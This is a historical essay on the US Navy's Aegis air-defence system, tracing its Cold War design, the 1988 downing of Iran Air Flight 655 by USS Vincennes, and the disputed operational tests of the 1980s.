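# The Aegis combat system: designed for Soviet missile raids, used in the crowded Persian Gulf

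## Aegis, the Gulf in 1988 and the loss of Flight 655

The Aegis combat system combines the radar, computers, displays and missile control of the US Navy's air-defence cruisers and destroyers. The Navy wanted it to protect aircraft carriers in the open ocean from massed Soviet missile attack, and first deployed it in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Five years later another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where American commanders worried about Iranian missiles launched from shore. On 3 July 1988 her crew shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

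### From an echo to a missile

An Aegis cruiser's main radar is the SPY-1. *AN/SPY-1 Radar*, from the defence reference site GlobalSecurity.org, contrasts it with ordinary naval radars, which turn on their masts and detect a given aircraft once per rotation. The SPY-1 has flat panels fixed to the ship's superstructure and steers its beams electronically, so it can return to a new echo at once. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*, the radar searches, tracks and guides missiles simultaneously and can follow more than 100 targets.

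*The shield of the fleet*, a Navy article (Watermolen, 2025), divides the Aegis process into detection, tracking, engagement and firing. Once the radar has a firm echo, the ship's command and decision computers open a track, which is a running record with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. The computers add data from other sensors and exchange tracks with nearby ships by radio link. The track then needs an identity, which an operator at a console can assign. A doctrine statement, a rule the crew has entered beforehand, can also assign one automatically to tracks that meet set conditions. If the captain decides to shoot, the weapon control computers calculate when to launch and where the missile and target will meet. The ship sends the Standard missile (SM-2) steering corrections for most of its flight, and a separate fire-control radar illuminates the target for the last stretch.

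Radar measures an aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, but identifying the aircraft requires judgement. The radar operators on Vincennes could not even distinguish a large aircraft from a small one.

The crew worked in the combat information centre, a darkened room of consoles and large screens. The screens were important enough that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry into the shootdown, described them before giving any findings. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is usually called the Fogarty report. The four screens, each 42 inches square, showed tracks as symbols over a map. A line on each symbol gave its heading and speed, and an operator could attach a short text label such as "F-14". The screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it,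 someone had to select the track at a console and read a number from a small text display, then look again to learn whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

### What IFF can prove

Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) is a radio system in which a ship's interrogator sends a query toward a radar contact and a transponder in the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, described how this works in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993). In the older modes, the query is a pair of pulses, and the transponder identifies the type of query by the gap between them.

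| Mode | Query | Users | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pulses, 3 microseconds apart | Military | A military code |
| 2 | Two pulses, 5 microseconds apart | Military | A military code |
| 3 (civil Mode A) | Two pulses, 8 microseconds apart | Military and civil | A code identifying the aircraft |
| C | Two pulses, 21 microseconds apart | Mainly civil | Altitude from the aircraft's own altimeter |
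| 4 | Encrypted string of pulses | Military, with the right key | Confirmation of a friend |

A reply in Mode 3 has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible codes. Operators write them as four digits from 0 to 7. On 3 July the tower at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airport on the Strait of Hormuz, assigned Flight 655 the code 6760.

Mode 4 is the secure one. A transponder answers only a valid encrypted query, so a correct reply is good evidence of a friend. (The American military has since moved to a successor, Mode 5; according to the equipment maker RTX, the responsible programme office stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020.)

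No other outcome is nearly as conclusive. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, but the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) that it may equally be a neutral, or a friend whose transponder is not working. Some American pilots told the agency that they had switched theirs off over Vietnam for fear of giving away their position. A Mode 3 reply is not much more informative than silence, because both civilian and military aircraft can send one. American ships had observed Iranian military aircraft replying in Modes 1, 2 and 3, and at times flying along commercial routes. The Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 did not reply in any mode.

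An airliner's civil transponder code is accurate, but an attacker can copy it, so the airliner cannot prove its identity the way a friendly military aircraft can. Other clues helped only a little. Radar emissions can reveal an aircraft's type, and the American ships detected none from the Airbus, but this did not rule out an F-14, which can fly with its radar off.

Orders for dealing with unidentified aircraft depend on what the defender stands to lose. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained, a carrier is a single target of enormous value, and one attacker getting through can cripple it. During hostilities, therefore, the Navy presumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly or at least harmless. Air forces defending a wide area with several layers of fighters and missiles could presume that an unidentified aircraft was not hostile, since the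 next layer would get another chance at an intruder. The Navy's rule made sense over empty ocean, where few civilian aircraft would be flying straight at the fleet, but the Gulf had heavy civilian air traffic.

### The Gulf in 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. Iraq bought Exocet anti-ship missiles from France in 1983 and began striking shipping the next year, hoping to cut Iran's oil income and end the ground war. Iran retaliated by attacking tankers. By 1987 both sides were regularly attacking neutral merchant ships, and the Fogarty report attributes 88 ship attacks that year to Iran. By then Iran was attacking mostly with the Revolutionary Guard's small, fast boats, which were armed with machine guns and rockets. Iranian fighters had seldom attacked shipping since August 1986, though two fired missiles at a Liberian tanker in February 1988.

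In 1987 the United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that it had placed under the American flag. That May an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the United States revised its rules of engagement, which govern when a commander may use force, to stress that captains need not wait to be fired on. In September it warned all airlines to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves to American warships. An Iranian mine badly damaged another frigate, USS Samuel B. Roberts, in April 1988. The Navy responded on 18 April by attacking Iranian oil platforms, and in the fighting that followed it sank or severely damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Iran then moved some of its F-14s, American-built fighters from the Shah's time, south to Bandar Abbas.

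All this took place in littoral waters, meaning waters close enough to a coast for land-based aircraft and missiles to reach. The airport at Bandar Abbas served both military and civil aircraft. The airway from there to Sharjah, on the Arab side, was only 123 nautical miles long and was one of 18 commercial routes that together covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. The radar on Vincennes first detected Flight 655 just after take-off, when the airliner was already within 47 nautical miles of the ship.

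### 3 July 1988

That morning Revolutionary Guard boats were challenging merchant ships near the strait, and one of them fired towards a helicopter from Vincennes. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, approached the boats and opened fire. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's director of history, places both ships inside Iranian territorial waters by then, which officials cut from the first public version of the inquiry. A few minutes into the gun battle, Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and climbed along its normal airway towards the fighting. An operator on Vincennes picked up a military Mode 2 code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and assigned it to the airliner, and word spread through the combat information centre that an F-14 was coming. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. In the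 final moments the captain, Will Rogers III, heard that the aircraft was descending, although it was still climbing. He fired two SM-2 missiles, which hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, about eight nautical miles from the ship.

### "Functioned as designed"

The first official accounts acknowledged no error by the Navy. President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* detailed. Suspicion had meanwhile fallen on Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described Navy leaders who had feared for weeks that the shootdown would damage the system's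 reputation, but the leaked findings blamed its operators.

There are two competing explanations for the loss of Flight 655. One is that Aegis, designed for Soviet missile raids, failed in the crowded Persian Gulf. The other is that the system worked, and the loss was due to people, orders and geography.

Fogarty favoured the second, at least as far as the equipment was concerned. He called Aegis's performance excellent, wrote that "it functioned as designed", and added that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computers' data alone. His evidence is strong on the narrow point that the radar did not mistake the Airbus for a fighter or measure a dive. Specialists at the Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, examined the ship's data tapes and found a steady climb, the civil code 6760, and no Mode 2 reply in the computer's record of the airliner. Men aboard a second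 frigate, USS Sides, had also seen the aircraft climbing and replying in Mode 3, and her captain had judged it no threat.

Aegis could function as designed and still lack something its crew needed, because a specification can leave things out. Crowe made this point in reviewing the inquiry, though he meant it as a defence, when he noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Fogarty and Crowe then both asked for changes to the design. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens, and to find a way of making the IFF query follow a selected aircraft automatically. On 3 July an operator had to move it by hand, and the inquiry concluded that he had left it pointing at the airfield. Crowe wanted more work on the displays, so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest. These requests are hard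 to reconcile with the view that the design played no part in the loss of Flight 655.

The tapes preserve what the computers held, but the investigators could not extract data from the display system, so they could not establish what Rogers and his two senior officers had done at their consoles.

In the official record, senior officers also disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty's remark about the computers' data implies that it might have, which puts the failure somewhere between the console readouts and the captain. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, leaned the same way when he wrote that the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". But Crowe thought that even if no one had said "F-14", the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact, presumed hostile, closing on a ship in the middle of a gunfight, and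 Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's mistakes would probably have changed nothing. The cause would then be the orders, the distance from the runway to the ship, and the decision to send her there, which the inquiry did not focus on.

Crowe blamed this on geography rather than the system. He conceded that operating close to an airfield on land could severely erode the early warning on which the value of Aegis largely depended. Fogarty went further in a less quoted opinion on commercial air traffic. He wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft primarily for the open ocean, and that its weapons could reach farther, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate a target.

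## The Soviet missile raid that Aegis was designed to stop

Since the 1950s, the US Navy had expected to meet Soviet missiles in the open ocean, the setting Fogarty had in mind. Its first guided-missile ships carried Terrier, Tartar or Talos missiles, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory had helped to develop. In May 1957 the Navy asked the laboratory to study how to defend the fleet against future air attack. *Typhon*, by Gussow and Prettyman, two veterans of the work that followed, describes the threat behind the request: Soviet nuclear weapons, and fast aircraft that carried supersonic anti-ship missiles and could jam radar. Later estimates added supersonic missiles fired from submarines.

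The existing ships were poorly equipped for this. They could sometimes fire the first missile soon after detecting a target, but in bad conditions this took several minutes. Each target also needed its own fire-control radar, and the Navy had already fitted as many of these as the ships could hold. The naval historian Norman Friedman explains in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* that the missile homed on radar energy reflected from its target, so a radar on the ship, the illuminator, had to keep its beam on the target from launch to explosion. If the missile sensed no reflection for a set time, typically 30 seconds, it destroyed itself. An illuminator therefore had to stand on the ship's centreline, where gun radars also needed space. Six seems to have been the most a ship could carry, and few carried that many.

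### From Typhon to Aegis

The laboratory proposed a system called Typhon, built around one electronically steered radar that would search the sky, track several hundred targets and guide missiles. A long-range missile would destroy jamming aircraft and bombers up to 200 nautical miles away. A medium-range missile, with a range of 40 nautical miles, would defend against mass attacks by low-flying or submarine-launched missiles. It was to react in 10 seconds, with another launch every 10 seconds after that.

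American industry could not yet build Typhon at an acceptable cost. The prototype radar alone needed 3,400 high-power amplifier tubes, and at sea aboard the test ship USS Norton Sound it was unreliable and could not detect targets far enough away. Gussow and Prettyman write that the programme was cancelled in November 1963, a year after the Navy had given up the cruiser meant to carry the system. Other histories from the same laboratory differ on whether the programme ended in 1962 or 1963. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who later ran the Aegis programme, liked to say that without Typhon there would have been no Aegis.

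In 1963 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a requirement for an Advanced Surface Missile System. According to Flanagan and Sweet's *AEGIS*, seven industrial teams offered designs, and a group under Rear Admiral Frederic Withington, recalled from retirement, combined their ideas into a single design, finishing in 1965. The Pentagon then held up development while it considered a joint system with the Army, whose own project became Patriot. The electronics company RCA won the Navy contract in 1969, and the system took the name Aegis the same year. Flanagan and Sweet write that the architecture engineers were installing in Ticonderoga in 1981 was substantially the one Withington's group had settled on 16 years earlier.

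A Pentagon paper of 1969 set minimum values for the system's performance, and missing one could end the programme. From these measures came five "cornerstones" of the design:

- fast reaction, to cope with fast, low-flying threats
- high firepower, to survive a saturation attack
- resistance to jamming and to clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea and weather
- high availability, so that the system would be ready when needed
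- area coverage, to defend the whole task force and not only the ship itself

Flanagan and Luke (1981), in *AEGIS*, find all five already present in the Typhon requirements of 1959. The Navy had long known what it wanted from such a ship, mostly speed and capacity.

The raid itself had meanwhile grown. Friedman describes large numbers of missile-carrying bombers, eventually including the supersonic Backfire. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who managed Aegis missile defence, adds in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that Soviet warships would also take part and that the missiles would reach a carrier and her escorts almost simultaneously, which made the raid dangerous.

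### How a raid saturates a ship

When an older ship with four illuminators detects a group of incoming missiles, it assigns an illuminator to each of the nearest four and fires two missiles at each. All four illuminators are busy until those engagements end, so the ship cannot guide a missile to a fifth incoming missile, even if that one is visible on the search radar and well within range. An enemy can therefore get past the ship's defenses without defeating its missiles if he sends more of his own than the ship can engage before they arrive.

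Aegis shortened the time an illuminator must spend on each target. Naval Gazing's *Aegis* (2018) explains that the SPY-1 tracks accurately enough to steer missiles close to their targets, so each missile needs an illuminator only for the last few seconds of flight. The illuminator can then turn to the next target, which allows many missiles to be in the air at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this is worth. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular ship. Suppose that both the older ship and the Aegis ship have four illuminators and fire two missiles at each target, and that a missile flies for 60 seconds. The number of targets the illuminators can serve in a minute is

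illuminators × 60 ÷ seconds of illumination per target.

For the older ship, this gives 4 × 60 ÷ 60, or 4. If an Aegis ship needs an illuminator for only 10 seconds per target, the result is 4 × 60 ÷ 10, or 24.

The launchers also limit how fast the ship can fire. The table uses an assumed maximum of ten pairs of missiles a minute in total for twin-arm launchers, which crews reload between shots from a magazine below. For vertical launchers, which hold each missile in its own cell, the assumed maximum is one missile every two seconds from each end of the ship.

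| Illustrative case | Older ship | Aegis, twin-arm launchers | Aegis, vertical launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illuminators | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Seconds of illumination per target | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Targets per minute the illuminators allow | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Targets per minute the launchers allow | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Targets the ship can engage per minute | 4 | 10 | 24 |

If the targets are twice as far away and the missiles fly for two minutes, the older ship's rate falls to two targets a minute, while the Aegis ship still needs to illuminate each target for only the last 10 seconds. But when the illuminators no longer limit the rate of fire, the launchers may. The first five Aegis cruisers, of which Vincennes was the third, had twin-arm launchers. Even for later ships, 24 targets a minute is a maximum. Naval Gazing puts the practical rate at one target every 10 seconds or less from each end of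 the ship, or at least 12 a minute in total.

The Navy needed this arithmetic for a whole carrier group. In 1981 Farris and Hunt, in *Battle Group Air Defense Analysis*, worked through a raid by 60 attackers, each with an even chance of damaging a ship if it got past the defences. They wanted an 80 per cent chance that no ship would suffer damage. If *k* is the probability of destroying any one attacker, the condition is

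(1 − 0.5 × (1 − *k*))⁶⁰ = 0.8,

and *k* comes out just above 0.99. Almost nothing can get through. If one defensive missile has a 0.5 chance of a kill, seven in a row will all miss only once in 128 tries, so seven missiles per attacker are enough. To fire all seven at once at every attacker would take 420 missiles. If the defenders can fire some, look at the result and fire the rest only at survivors, the average drops to 4.2 per attacker, or 251 for the raid. That second chance exists only if they detect the attackers early enough to use it.

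Then there is the rate of fire. Farris and Hunt calculated the number of attackers that a group could handle as

*N* = *R* × *T* × *S* ÷ *e*,

where *R* is the number of engagements each ship can start per minute, *T* the minutes available, *S* the number of ships and *e* the average number of engagements per attacker. They set *R* at 10. A pair of missiles destroys its target three times in four, and the remaining quarter need a second pair, which makes *e* 1.25. The time available is the length of the raid plus one minute. If all the missiles arrive together, one ship can handle 10 × 1 ÷ 1.25, or 8. Five ships can handle 40, and the raid still wins. If the same missiles arrive over four minutes, a single ship has five minutes to work in and can handle 40 by herself.

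Stretching the raid to four minutes therefore helped the defence as much as adding four ships. The carrier's fighters were responsible for this. They would attack the bombers far out, destroy jamming aircraft and disrupt the timing of the launch. With the kill probability assumed here, one in 16 attackers would still survive two pairs of missiles, so two or three of those 40 would come within range of the ships' short-range weapons. Farris and Hunt concluded that no layer of the defence, including Aegis, was sufficient without the others.

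These results depend on inputs that nobody had been able to check in battle. According to Phillips in *Battle Group Operations*, the US Navy had fought only one major action against guided anti-ship weapons, off Okinawa in 1945, and those weapons were kamikaze aircraft guided by their pilots. Nobody had used anti-ship missiles against American forces in Korea or Vietnam. The kill probability of 0.5 and the ten engagements a minute were planning figures, much more useful for comparing kinds of fleet than for predicting how a given fight would end.

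### Three minutes

Phillips explains the emphasis on speed with the example of an enemy missile launched from 100 nautical miles away, which at Mach 3 arrives in about three minutes. In that time the group has to open a track, identify it as a target, judge the threat and decide whether to engage. Someone must choose which ship will fire and pass the order. That ship then has to point a fire-control radar, compute the trajectory, launch a missile, guide it to the intercept, check the result and fire again if it missed. In a large raid the group might have several dozen of these sequences running at once.

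Such a missile covers about 33 nautical miles a minute. An older ship that needed three minutes to fire its first shot would not get one off. A 30-second hesitation would let the missile come about 17 nautical miles closer and might leave no time for a second shot. In CSIS's discussion, Druggan says that reaction time "leads to some level of automation".

The case for automation was strongest for the most mechanical work. When the laboratory's staff studied radar performance in fleet exercises, they found that the radars usually detected the targets but the operators fell behind. According to Dobbins and Luke, in *From Kamikaze to Aegis*, the operators could not handle the number of echoes on their screens or carry out the manual steps of tracking quickly enough. Unlike a person working with a grease pencil or a cursor, a computer can follow a hundred echoes without tiring.

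Identifying a radar echo and deciding whether to shoot at it are a different kind of work, but in Phillips's sequence they have to fit into the same three minutes as everything else.

The Navy dealt with this by letting commanders choose how much to delegate. *Battle Group Antiair Warfare Coordination*, Phillips and Prettyman's account of how an Aegis cruiser would direct a group's air defence, refers to manual, semi-automated and automated controls. A naval weapons textbook, FAS's *Command, Control, and Communication*, uses the same division for combat direction systems in general. Broadly, under manual control, people identify each contact, choose the weapon and order the launch. Under semi-automatic control, the computers prepare the engagement, for instance by working out which weapon can reach the target and when, and a person gives the order. Under fully automatic control, the computers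 carry on to the launch unless someone stops them.

Aegis could work at the automatic end of this range. Flanagan and Luke wrote that its radar allowed the ship to engage air and surface targets "from detection through interception without operator intervention". According to Naval Gazing, an operator could veto the automatic engagement of threatening targets. On 16 May 1974 the development model aboard Norton Sound detected, tracked and engaged two drones automatically, and its missile physically struck the second. Once Ticonderoga was ready, people disputed how far success against drones predicted success in war.

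A ship that fires unless someone vetoes the launch will fire even when people are slow, confused or silent, whereas a ship that needs an order will not. Against 60 incoming missiles a commander might well prefer the veto, because the likely mistake is to fire too late.

J. T. Threston of RCA thought this kind of relationship between people and machines would become common. Using Aegis as his main example, he wrote in RCA Engineer (1983) that the human was withdrawing from direct participation and becoming "a policy maker and provider of high-level instruction". In an Aegis ship, the policy takes the form of doctrine statements. People therefore make much of the judgement hours or days before a contact, when they have time to think but cannot assess the actual aircraft.

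Captain Rogers decided to fire the missiles that Vincennes launched at Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, so automatic firing did not cause the loss of the aircraft. If the design of Aegis contributed, it did so through the information it gave him and how quickly it provided it.

### What the designers assumed

Some of the engineers' assumptions appear as explicit numbers in their published accounts. The rest have to be inferred from what the engineers included and left out, which is weaker evidence.

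Dobbins and Luke expected a crowded sky, with "heavy saturation attacks" in any major naval engagement, and Farris and Hunt modeled a raid of 60 enemy vehicles. The size of that raid suggests that most contacts would be hostile. Farris and Hunt's calculation treated all 60 as known enemies, so it left out the problem of identification. In their equations, each attacker that gets through lowers the group's chance of escaping damage, but no term accounts for a missile that hits the wrong aircraft. Such a model can only support the case for firing more missiles sooner. That is reasonable for working out how much firepower a fleet needs. It does not show that Farris and Hunt expected only enemies in the sky, since they listed the density of surrounding air and surface traffic among the conditions that a fuller study had to define.

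The assumption of long warning is also explicit, at least in part. Phillips's three minutes begin with detection at 100 nautical miles, and Farris and Hunt wanted surveillance and early-warning aircraft so that the first line of defence could start at maximum range. Their example uses 251 missiles instead of 420, a reduction that depends on long warning. Yet the first of the cornerstones was fast reaction against low-flying threats, which come over a ship's horizon late, so the designers had clearly prepared for short warning as well. Friedman writes in his history for Defense Media Network that after the Cold War the Navy expected to work near hostile coasts, where missiles might appear without notice, and valued Aegis because it reacted faster than the alternatives. Being close to shore did not in itself put the ship outside her design, but it removed the time to identify a contact. Admiral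 Crowe's 1988 remark about the loss of early warning near an airfield is best read as referring to that lost time.

The idea that few neutrals would be present comes from later writers, above all Fogarty, who thought the Navy had developed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean. The design documents support him mostly by leaving identification out. None of the five cornerstones concerns it, and the eight elements that Flanagan and Luke count in the Aegis weapon system, from the radar to the missiles, include no equipment for it. RCA's diagram of the ship in RCA Engineer places an "identification system" among the sensors of the larger, 25-element combat system. So the ship had the equipment, but identification was not among the things the Pentagon had set out to measure.

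The vocabulary is further evidence of this. Phillips and Prettyman write that the ships of a group need to share tracks of friendly units and of those that are "hostile, or potentially hostile". An airliner is neither friendly nor hostile, so the closest category for it is "potentially hostile".

These omissions can be explained innocently. The cornerstones grew partly out of the failings of the Terrier, Tartar and Talos ships, which had reacted too slowly and lacked capacity, so they need not have covered everything that mattered. Still, although the Navy could have stopped the programme if the system reacted too slowly, no cornerstone required it to ask how well a crew could recognise a neutral aircraft.

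The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, wrote in *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program* (1981) that the purpose of Aegis was to protect carrier battle groups from missiles launched from the air and the sea. According to Phillips, a group has one to four carriers with about 100 aircraft each. Roughly a third of these aircraft work on air defence: fighters, jamming aircraft, tankers and the E-2C, a propeller aircraft with a large radar on its back. The fighters operate 100 to 300 nautical miles out. The ships' missiles cover the area inside that ring, and each ship's short-range weapons cover the last five miles.

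This arrangement helps with identification by adding observers and time. An E-2C can watch a contact from its first appearance and pass the track to the cruiser, and Phillips and Prettyman wanted the Aegis ship's picture to include data from the edge of the group and beyond. An aircraft flying at 500 knots needs 12 minutes to cross the 100 nautical miles between the inner edge of the fighters' zone and the carrier, and before that a fighter pilot may already have flown close enough to look at it. The pilot's role is an inference from where the fighters patrolled. Phillips includes "identification of friends and threats" among the critical matters in an air battle, but he does not assign it to the pilots. If the inference is right, the Navy's plans for the open ocean spread the work of identification across the group, and a cruiser operating without the group's aircraft would have kept her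 firepower but lost much of that help.

### Friendly aircraft, unknown aircraft and other missions

The designers of Aegis knew that not everything in the air would be a target. Farris and Hunt warned about friendly aircraft flying through the zones in which ships would be firing missiles. A carrier under attack has dozens of its own aircraft in the air, some of them returning damaged or short of fuel from the direction of the enemy. A defence that could not tell them from the attackers would shoot down the aircraft that formed its own outer layer. McCloskey, in *APL Sea Duty with the Surface Fleet*, wrote in 1986 that Aegis could follow whole squadrons while keeping them straight "as friend or foe (or unknown until identified)". He had watched the cruiser USS Yorktown track dozens of aircraft in an exercise in which an Orange Force attacked from a naval base on land and a Blue Force defended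 from the carrier.

The exercise was good practice for the battle the Navy expected. In McCloskey's account, though, the aircraft belonged to one side or the other, and "unknown" was a temporary label that a contact had until it got a firmer one. In the Gulf, an aircraft could stay unknown until it had flown past.

The Navy had also never presented the ship as fit for only one job. Flanagan and Luke list shore bombardment, support for amphibious landings, convoy escort, trailing hostile ships, blockade, and search and rescue. Landings take place at a coast, and convoys may pass through shipping lanes that others use. On paper, escorting tankers past Iran was the kind of mission the class had been built for. But Flanagan and Luke were listing what the ship could do, and they had an interest in her success. The quantitative work that they and their colleagues published was about the raid.

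The strongest defence of the design is that crews could adapt it. When a ship arrived in a new place, its crew could use new doctrine statements to change how the computers treated a contact, as the crew of Vincennes did for the Gulf. The military specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, treats it as normal practice for crews to insert doctrine by hand to adjust the automated reactions to suit the threat and the surroundings.

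However, a rule can use only the data in the computers, and none of that data could prove that an aircraft was an airliner. The Soviet missile that Aegis was designed around did not pose this problem, because anything the radar measured coming in at Mach 3 was clearly not an airliner.

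## The operational tests of 1983 to 1986 and the dispute over them

The Navy tested Aegis by flying small numbers of target drones at USS Ticonderoga and simulating other engagements at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, because nobody could stage a raid by 60 Soviet missiles. These were operational tests, in which ordinary sailors work the system under conditions meant to resemble combat.

The results started an argument in Congress that was still going on when Vincennes shot down Flight 655. According to Time, critics then complained both that nobody had adequately tested Aegis and that it suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. There is good evidence for the complaint about testing. But the critics mostly wanted harder versions of the same drone shoots, which would have shown little about how Aegis would perform in the Gulf.

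### From software failures to a week off Puerto Rico

According to Hone, Smith and Easton's history *AEGIS: Evolutionary or Revolutionary Technology?*, Congress had threatened in a 1974 conference report to withhold future money unless Aegis passed a test under operational conditions and was then maintained at sea by "shipboard personnel only". The Navy moved the prototype from RCA's plant to the test ship Norton Sound and fired at a variety of targets in January 1975. The results persuaded the Navy Secretary to release the money.

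Ticonderoga went through her qualification trials in April 1983, three months after she joined the fleet. That summer Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican who often attacked expensive weapons programmes, alleged that her combat system had failed its operational evaluation. Senator Gary Hart, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, took up the allegation and asked in the Wall Street Journal, "Do we have a testing and reporting system that is fundamentally dishonest?" Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, acknowledged that software had failed in the trials and promised more tests in September.

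Those tests did not go smoothly either. According to GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), the congressional auditors' study of Pentagon testing, the SPY-1 radar was malfunctioning by the middle of the test. The ship stopped the test, returned to port for repairs with outside help, and then resumed. Watkins and the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, both wrote to Smith to reassure him. In his letter of 11 October, Lehman called Aegis "the most carefully tested combat system ever built".

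Nine days later Ticonderoga left for the Mediterranean, and she was off Beirut from 15 November to 26 December, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Ticonderoga (CG-47)*. When Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa questioned Lehman about the ship in February 1984, Lehman said that she was performing splendidly and accused Grassley of grandstanding. A week later unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the Pentagon's research chief had warned the Defense Secretary of serious design problems. Lehman conceded to reporters that "actual missile kills ... have not been that impressive". Hone and colleagues write that at about the same time he privately ordered "a fully challenging test series".

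Ticonderoga carried out the test near Puerto Rico on 23–29 April 1984. Beforehand, a special Navy engineering unit found and repaired flaws in the ship's equipment, including a component that had caused failures in earlier tests. Watkins praised the results at a press conference.

The Navy had been running simulated engagements at Moorestown since 1979, and it tested later versions of the radar there in 1986.

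| Date | Place | What the Navy tested | Outcome on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1979 | Moorestown | SPY-1A radar for the first cruisers; simulated engagements only | Highly successful, according to the Pentagon's test office |
| April 1983 | Ticonderoga | Qualification trials | Software failures |
| September 1983 | Ticonderoga, at sea | Missiles against drones | Radar fault, then repairs in port |
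| April 1984 | Ticonderoga, near Puerto Rico | Missiles against drones, with jamming | Praised by the Navy; official figures secret |
| September 1984 | Ticonderoga | A newer SM-2 missile (Block II) | Tracking as good as in April, according to the test office |
| 1986 | Aegis cruiser, at sea | Missiles against drones | Official figures secret |
| 1986 | Moorestown | SPY-1B radar for later cruisers; simulated engagements | Success rate in line with earlier simulations |
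| June 1986 | Moorestown | SPY-1D radar for destroyers, with one panel instead of four | Detection and tracking only, no engagements |

### Ten out of eleven

GAO deleted the success rates from the public version of its study. The hit counts in circulation come from a text by Forecast International, a defence market research firm, that someone reposted on an internet forum. Nothing in the released official record confirms them, and the text puts the April trial at eight days, one more than Hone and colleagues' dates allow. The counts are worth examining with those limits in mind.

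On this account, the April trial cost $30 million and Ticonderoga destroyed 10 of 11 drones. The one it missed was part of a group of four that arrived together. Two flew at the cruiser and two at imaginary ships it had to protect, a battleship 17 miles away and an oiler nine miles away. The drone aimed at the oiler, launched from 70,000 feet, got through because it crossed the beams of several jammers and because the testers had used heavy chaff, metal strips that fill a radar screen with false echoes. In an earlier test, which the text does not date, the ship had hit only six of 18 targets, a result attributed to poor crew training.

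If the counts are right and Ticonderoga had the same chance of hitting a drone in both tests, luck alone would have favoured April this heavily about three times in a thousand, so something else had probably changed. By April the crew had more practice and an outside team had repaired the equipment, and the conditions may also have been easier. The totals from the two tests can't show how much each of these contributed.

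GAO's unclassified text fits the same pattern. GAO wrote that success in engaging targets was generally consistent across the sea tests, except in April 1984. It deleted its description of the exception, but a later passage describes the April tests as "highly successful". The result that the Navy publicised was therefore probably better than those of the tests before and after it.

Eleven drones are also too few to establish how good the system was. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a ship destroys at least nine drones in ten, testers need 29 hits in a row, because a ship that hit exactly nine in ten would do that less than one time in 20 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The battle group in Farris and Hunt's calculation had to destroy 99 attackers in 100, which would take 299 hits in a row to show with the same confidence.

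Combining the tests does not solve the problem, because the Navy ran them against several types of target, with and without jamming. GAO found that no single scenario had enough shots for a statistically valid result. A ship with a 50 percent chance of hitting each drone would still hit four out of four about once in 16 tries. The Navy's testers reported each set of results separately and did not mention that the samples were too small.

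### What the auditors found

Smith kept up his campaign, and in June 1987 he and three other members of the House asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon tested weapons. GAO did its fieldwork between September 1987 and March 1988 and published its report on 26 July 1988, 23 days after the shootdown of Flight 655. The shootdown affected how people read the report, but it did not prompt the study or supply its evidence. Time, reporting the findings, described Aegis as the system American ships were using in the Persian Gulf.

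The members asked more about a new office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), than about any one weapon. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services were testing realistically or reporting fully. The office had no permanent director until April 1985, after Ticonderoga's three main sets of tests. Its report on fiscal 1983 testing covered ranges, targets and funding, but not how any particular weapon had performed.

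GAO chose six weapons that had recently reached the full-production decision. One was the Aegis system for a new class of destroyer, the DDG-51. The first of these destroyers would not go to sea until 1990, so the Pentagon based its case for buying them on the cruiser tests, which GAO re-examined.

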